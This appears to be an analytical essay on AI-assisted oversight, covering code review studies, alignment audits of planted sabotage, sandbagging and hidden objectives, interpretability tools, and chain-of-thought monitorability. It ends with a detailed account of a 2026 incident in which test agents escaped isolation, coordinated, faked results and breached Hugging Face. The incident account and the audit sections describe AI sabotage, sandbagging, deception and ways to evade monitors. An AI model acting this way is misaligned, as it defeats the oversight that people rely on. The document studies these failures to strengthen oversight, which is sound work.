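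Public projects show a similar decline in human attention, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. This gap disappeared when the analysis accounted for who had contributed the code. For pull requests from people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. But the same kind of contributor was already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when the rate was about 50%.

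Developers use AI to help them review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed said they used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89% said they checked whether AI comments on it were valid. Only 13% to 23% said they let AI write review comments on its own. These answers are self-reported, and developers who review with AI may still approve code too quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

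### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A reviewer with enough time may still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests participants had to run did not detect. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

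The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so it would have been almost useless for deciding which work needed a second reviewer. In the debate experiments, by contrast, people's confidence had helped to identify their better judgments.

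Most of the participants had not simply trusted the tests. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in less targeted ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what might be wrong. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

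An AI critic such as CriticGPT might help most at this point by proposing the right test. But if the critic misread the requirement in the same way as the agent, the faulty code would pass its tests. Participants could ask the agent for tests, and some did, but the study did not compare people with and without a separate critic.

Skill with the programming language mattered more than familiarity with agents. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This gap is a problem for the idea that agents will let less skilled people do more advanced work, because those people may be unable to tell when the work is wrong.

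Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The programs were short and nobody's business depended on them, which might make people less careful than at work. But the agent was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, counting those where the tests failed openly, which should have made people suspicious.

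That suspicion may have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But if one success is enough to make a reviewer relax, this could happen many times a day with a good coding agent.

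## Auditing models with interpretability tools and red-teaming

An alignment audit examines a model for hidden goals and harmful tendencies, usually before release, rather than checking its work one piece at a time as a code reviewer would. Professional sign-off has no close counterpart to this. An auditor can put a model through thousands of staged situations, repeat any of them with one word changed, and look at the model's internal computation while it answers, which no law firm can do with a junior lawyer.

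### The auditing game

Audits are hard to evaluate because an auditor who finds nothing may have missed something. Marks and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

The objective was a form of reward hacking. The model had learned to cater to the biases of reward models instead of giving better answers.

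*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, since the model had been trained not to reveal it. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and nobody can repeat the game with the same people because they now know the answer.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors have adopted. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may contain information that the model withholds when it responds as the assistant.

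### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat the auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

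Pooling helped less than it might have. If the runs were independent, just four of them would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the pooling step sometimes failed to pick out the right finding.

Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to the agent's successes. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model. The success rates may be too high, though, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

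A second agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### One researcher and 2,100 transcripts

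That review mattered a great deal in a later test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor ran about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

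He judged all five correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew three of the five were saboteurs. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three.

The automated auditor's summaries of single transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, the most blatant saboteur disabled the monitor's detection and reported the problem fixed. The auditor's overall report included clear examples of sabotage by this model. For the other two saboteurs, the auditor lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, possibly because even the harmless versions behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models. Bowman found most of that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

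This is one of the clearest cases in which a human and an AI together did better than the AI alone. The experiment didn't test a human working without the AI, but a person trying to read every transcript in two hours would have had at most three and a half seconds for each. The AI's ranking made the human's judgment possible, much as risk scores directed the Swedish radiologists to the mammograms that needed a second reader.

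The test was also fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage and sometimes sabotaged ordinary coding tasks, not only Anthropic's. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove sabotage. However, the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

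### Auditors against an opposing team

Auditors did far worse when other researchers were trying to beat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbaggers.

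| Stage | Methods available to the auditors | Time allowed | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reading transcripts, prompting, reading internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second | The same, plus further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the auditors accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they judged one model in five correctly. Calling every model honest would have been right for three of the five. The auditors had done better in a practice round with simpler models, although they missed one sandbagger there too.

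UK AISI, the government institute that ran the game, reports in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that methods using only a model's outputs had very little success. Small classifiers trained on internal activity did better, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell which alarms to trust.

The most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so the auditors still could not be sure which ones were. That uncertainty may not matter much to a developer who only needs to know how capable a model is, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted in other ways.

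The contest may have been harder for the auditors than a real audit would be, because Taylor and colleagues let the opposing team train models directly to sandbag. A model that developed the same strategy by itself would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and that reasoning might expose it. The contest also involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it provides little evidence about how often auditors would fail in general.

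### The cost of an audit

Even the failed audit took little time by the standards of professional review. Its two stages allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model. Auditing 20 models a year at that rate would take a company 960 hours, less than half of what the Los Angeles court now spends on default judgments. At Bowman's pace, it would take about eight hours.

Auditing models changes how Naito's condition applies, because the items to review are models rather than individual outputs. One model may produce billions of outputs, too many for anyone to spend even a second on each, but an expert can spend days examining the model itself. Auditing also avoids approval fatigue, because the expert investigates a question instead of repeatedly answering the same prompt.

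The number of models is growing too, and Anthropic warns that unassisted auditors may not keep up as development accelerates. A model may behave differently once a customer gives it new tools or instructions, so one audit may not cover every use.

An audit cannot replace all checks on individual outputs either. It might show that a model tends to invent court decisions, but it cannot show a lawyer which citations in a particular brief are false.

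### Tools in the hands of an AI auditor

A tool that helps an expert may not help an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 planted behaviours and not to admit to it. For example, some models flattered the user, and others secretly favoured Russian interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

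| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with another AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
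| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Their advantage came from another AI's help, because the same techniques without it did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often did not use these techniques. When it could have the model continue plain text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used this option in two thirds of its runs.

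Interpretability tools helped only on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools raised the agent's average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples, and they made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features, pointed to programming competitions. That was a good clue because the model cheated on programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Making a model more honest did harm because it often reported faults it did not have, and the agent investigated them.

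The tools sometimes worked well. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. A better agent might close more of the gap, and a human expert might have recognised the clue about programming competitions.

The success rates are also based on lenient scoring. The agent could make ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

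### Red-teaming before release

Red-teaming has an advantage over other forms of review because developers can keep every failure they find and test for it again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that automated attackers and people inside and outside the company tried to get the model to break its rules, and that OpenAI checked that methods found in earlier rounds no longer worked. A doctor who catches an error in an AI-drafted reply fixes only that reply, unless someone uses the error to improve the tool.

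Red-teaming mostly finds behavior that its scenarios can provoke. The red-teaming tool in AuditBench ran 106 scenarios on each model, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. An agent given the tool's summaries identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. On models that withheld information from users who might harm animals, its successes fell from 60 runs with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. The agent spent its time on the hypotheses that the summaries suggested and explored less on its own.

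Some tests of frontier models have been reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four such models, including one pre-release version, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage.

### Faults that nobody planted

Nearly all of this evidence concerns planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

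An AI agent then had to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some runs, use one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation. A planted behaviour often shows up inside a model as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools reported both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never that the cause led to the behaviour. The researchers checked one tool for explicit statements of this link and found them for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

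The test covers only some of the possible uses of interpretability. Anyone could answer its questions by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, and a full investigation of that kind costs only $1 to $2. Auditors need interpretability more when no such experiment is available, for example when they want to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The predictor was also an AI, and a human expert might have learned more from the tools. Still, failure on questions with checkable answers makes success on harder ones seem less likely.

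Planted faults can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. The paper examined 19 such models with the logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate state into the words it would produce if it stopped there. The lens revealed planted behaviours better in models that had kept more of their original abilities. Results on planted faults, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to real models.

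### Reading words before the model writes them

A more recent tool lets an overseer see some of what a model is working with but has not written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens by asking what an internal state tends to make the model say at any later point, instead of only in the next word. If $h$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$, the lens computes

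$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Here $J_\ell$ measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the state at layer $\ell$ makes the model more likely to say.

Some of these lists would interest an auditor. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or search results containing hidden instructions, words related to the bug or the instructions appeared in the lens before the model had written anything about them. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to a reward model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code.

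But the lens gives the overseer isolated words, which someone must still interpret. "Bias" might mean that the model is exploiting a bias, avoiding one, or reading an article about one. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token (a word or word fragment that the model handles as a unit), and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The lens's larger limitation is that it cannot read most of a model's internal features. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the features it can read, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with complex reasoning. A harmful plan that needs several steps of reasoning is therefore more likely to show up in the lens than a harmful habit. Finding no suspicious words with the lens is weak evidence that a model is safe.

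### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in use, a problem radiologists don't face when they examine a tumour. Auditors cannot solve this by running more tests of the same kind, because the model may detect those too.

This affects how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose that the chance of a hidden fault before the audit is $p$, and that the audit would find the fault with probability $d$. If the audit raises no false alarms, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

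$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If the chance that a model has a fault is 10% before an audit, a clean result lowers it to 4.5% when the audit finds 58% of faults, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench. The chance falls only to 8% when the audit finds 22%, the average rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the detection rate $d$ is zero and the chance remains 10%, however many tests the auditors run.

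Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, and when they removed the corresponding internal activity, some models showed malicious tendencies that they had not shown before. This supports both sides, because the ordinary test would have given too favourable a result, but the interpretability tool let the researchers discover this.

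One of the sabotaging models in Bowman's audit also considered whether it was in a test. Bowman could see this because the model had written it down, along with its hidden goal.

### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is the most convenient way for an overseer to learn why a model did something, because it requires no special tools and both people and monitors can do it. But the written reasoning isn't guaranteed to reflect what determines the model's behaviour. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

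In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become a weaker check. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI describes the overall change in monitorability as a "substantial decrease" in Astra's system card.

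OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both claims may be true, but the first makes the second harder to assess. If the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, a model whose reasoning became less incriminating would receive fewer flags even if its conduct had not improved. Flags based only on actions would not have this problem. According to an extract in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card defines monitorability as how far the reasoning reveals misbehaviour that does occur, so better conduct cannot explain the decline in monitorability.

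The trend may continue at other companies. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's looped design, in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

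OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate because it does not depend on what the model writes. But developers are in a much better position to use it than outside auditors. UK AISI notes that the most promising methods in its own game (reading internal activity and training the model further) require more access than external evaluators often receive.

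## Monitoring alerts before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and they looked for a way to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

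OpenAI's staff and security tools had detected signs of trouble weeks before the breach. The incident is therefore evidence of how an organisation responds to a correct warning, which the experiments on critics and audits could not provide.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
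| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up a new message board | None reported |
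| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the evaluation that day |

The first warning came about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the activity or whom it told.

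The alert of 27 June went to the staff on call for security incidents. They traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run. The agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not say why. One guess is that suspicious network activity looked normal in a test of hacking ability.

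On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They closed the routes they knew about, and evaluations resumed two days later. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

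The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that in one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Acting on the May warning would have given training less opportunity to reinforce this behaviour.

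The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests was unrelated to Hugging Face. It arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Five and a half hours was a slow response to AI agents, though it might be respectable for a human intruder.

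### The monitors that were not running

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that watches networks and accounts. OpenAI also has monitors that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, says that these monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. They did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

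OpenAI was therefore watching the agents that helped its staff write code more closely than agents that were practising attacks with reduced safeguards. It may have thought the evaluations needed less monitoring because the agents were supposed to be isolated. Wide coverage of coding agents also doesn't show how well people handled the resulting alerts.

There was a good reason to leave out safeguards such as a classifier that blocks attacks, which would have defeated the purpose of testing attacking ability. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads and reports, because it would not have changed the agents' scores, although it uses computing power.

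OpenAI does not say whether the monitors covered the earlier training runs in which agents first began to leave each other messages. If they did, either they raised no alert or nobody acted on one.

### Replaying the incident

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is quite plausible because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One that refused to join described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking", which even a fairly simple monitor could have flagged.

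A replay is still weaker evidence than a test that OpenAI had set up beforehand. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the replay tests it on behaviour it was improved to catch, whereas the next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

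OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate. That rate matters here because an ExploitGym agent is supposed to reason about attacking software, so the monitor must distinguish the attack the agent was assigned from one it was not. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Suppose there were 30,000, and the monitor wrongly sent a severe alert for 1% of them. The security team would receive 300 false pages and, at half an hour each, spend 150 hours investigating them. At 0.1%, the investigations would take 15 hours, which a team could manage.

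Reports of real but minor misconduct could also overwhelm the team. The storage area holding the main message board contained about 20 million files and directories, including about 1.2 million for the agents' messages. From a random sample, METR estimated that over 90% of the rest also related to agents cheating on cyber tasks. A monitor that reported every instance of cheating would have been right nearly every time but of little use, so a monitor also needs to identify which cases are dangerous.

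The agents' attempts to falsify records raise another doubt. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one faked result, where the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The fakes were small, obvious tests meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts. But OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

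The agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, and this would have helped a reasoning monitor. Such monitors may work less well on later models, since OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI ran a second replay with auto-review, a system that checks coding agents' riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Hindsight is somewhat less of a concern here, because OpenAI already offered auto-review to customers and does not report adjusting it for the incident. But the runs all came from the incident, so they can't measure how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work. Auto-review can also ask the user to confirm an action, but nobody is there to answer during an unattended evaluation.

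Both replays end when the tool raises an alert, but the events of 27 June happened after an alert. That alert came two weeks before the breach, a much longer warning than the extra day or so OpenAI claims for the new monitor. An alert that quoted an agent's plan to attack another company might have persuaded staff more easily than a report of odd network traffic. But the staff who investigated on 27 June had already found the message board, and they let the run continue.

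In a better test, researchers would choose the monitor and its alert threshold in advance and run them on new work. They would occasionally plant a harmless imitation of an escape without telling the people on call. They would then count the false alarms and measure how long it took someone to stop the run. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. These could provide part of the evidence if they also test the people who receive the alerts.

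### Who has to act

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also changed what happens after an alert.

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
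3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
4. OpenAI is building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded to the page within a short time.

In August, pausing the work still depended on a person, and OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. CyberScoop's report that unresolved problems "will automatically pause the work" goes further than OpenAI's announcement.

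The rules differ mainly in what happens when people do nothing or can't make up their minds.

| Arrangement | Nobody responds | Staff respond but are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide whether to stop the run, as on 27 June | It continues | It probably continues |
| Staff must pause unless they can show the alert is false | It continues | It pauses |
| The system pauses the run and a person must restart it | It pauses | It stays paused |

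If a person has to respond to an alert before an experiment stops, letting it run is the easy choice. That person may be asleep or dealing with another problem, and has to justify interrupting a colleague's expensive work. An automatic pause works even if nobody notices the alert in time, and the colleague then has to justify restarting the experiment.

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts about runs that are all dangerous. Staff respond in time to 70 and stop 56 of those runs. If runs continue by default, 44 dangerous runs go on, 30 because nobody responded in time and 14 because staff misjudged them. If the system automatically pauses every flagged run first, and staff make the same judgments, only the 14 misjudged runs go on.

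By that standard, an automatic pause alone might not have prevented the breach, because the on-call staff who responded on 27 June could have restarted the run. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts would probably have helped more. The staff had confirmed that the alert was genuine, so the rule would have required them to pause the run.

Even that might only have delayed the breach. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations after the 5 July alert, but restarted them before the leaders in charge of the response understood what the agents had been doing. Restarting a run therefore needs as much care as pausing one. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It could also require whoever approves a restart to see all earlier warnings about the same agents, which would have brought the May and June observations together.

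The new time limits, half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to decide, look adequate for an incident like this one. On 19 July, they would have led to a pause at about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets. At Hugging Face, the agents needed almost 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to administrative control across several groups of machines. A faster attack would leave less time to respond, and the half hour for notifying staff is only a goal.

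Pausing also has drawbacks. A false alarm might interrupt days of computation, and researchers who get many false alarms will push for a higher threshold. Staff could also start approving restarts out of habit, as developers do with permission prompts. These drawbacks are fairly acceptable in an evaluation because no customer is waiting for the result. A company would find it much harder to suspend a service that a hospital depends on.

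### Unused tools or ignored warnings

The incident supports two different conclusions about AI-assisted oversight.

Supporters of the tools can argue that OpenAI had adequate monitors and failed to use them. Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning, so on this view the breach is not evidence against reasoning monitors. The remedy would be to switch the monitors on everywhere, which OpenAI is now trying to do.

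Sceptics can reply that OpenAI received several warnings even without a reasoning monitor, and let the evaluations continue or resume. Even good monitoring software protects nobody if its alerts lead to no action. The lawyer who learned that a database could not find his citations, but left the wrong reference numbers in his brief, made a mistake similar to OpenAI's on a smaller scale.

Each conclusion fits a different part of the timeline. In May and June, OpenAI's staff knew about the message board but had no rule requiring them to act. OpenAI reports no alert between 8 and 13 July, when a reasoning monitor could have raised one. The second failure is easier to correct, because a company can switch on a monitor faster than it can change how its teams share bad news.

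OpenAI accepts part of the sceptics' case, listing weaknesses in how it handled early warnings among the causes of the incident. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have". The evidence from 27 June fits "should have" better.

The comparison with professional sign-off has limits. Cigna's doctors approved thousands of denials without reading the files, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a single alert and reached the wrong conclusion. OpenAI does not report how many other alerts the staff were handling, so outsiders cannot tell whether overload contributed. If it did not, more time would not have solved the problem.

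### An investigation that relied on AI

METR's investigation is also an example of AI-assisted oversight. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. METR believes similar work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without AI.

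The agents made mistakes that people did not always notice quickly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three researchers could only spot-check.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, which METR had asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since other agents had approved it. A human reader had to correct both Sol agents.

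About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR found no sign that its assistants lied about what they read, but could not rule it out. Using an unrelated model would have reduced this worry, though models from different companies share many errors.

### What outsiders could check

No independent investigator has published a check of the claim about the reasoning monitor. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed scope of METR's work excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings but does not say whether the replay was among them.

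According to The Decoder, METR proposes that later investigations also establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned remedies address the root causes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments in drafting. METR stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

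The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the missed warnings and a gap in European law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, so the requirement may not apply.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. With such records, outsiders could repeat OpenAI's replay. They could also count the false alarms if the records included ordinary runs.
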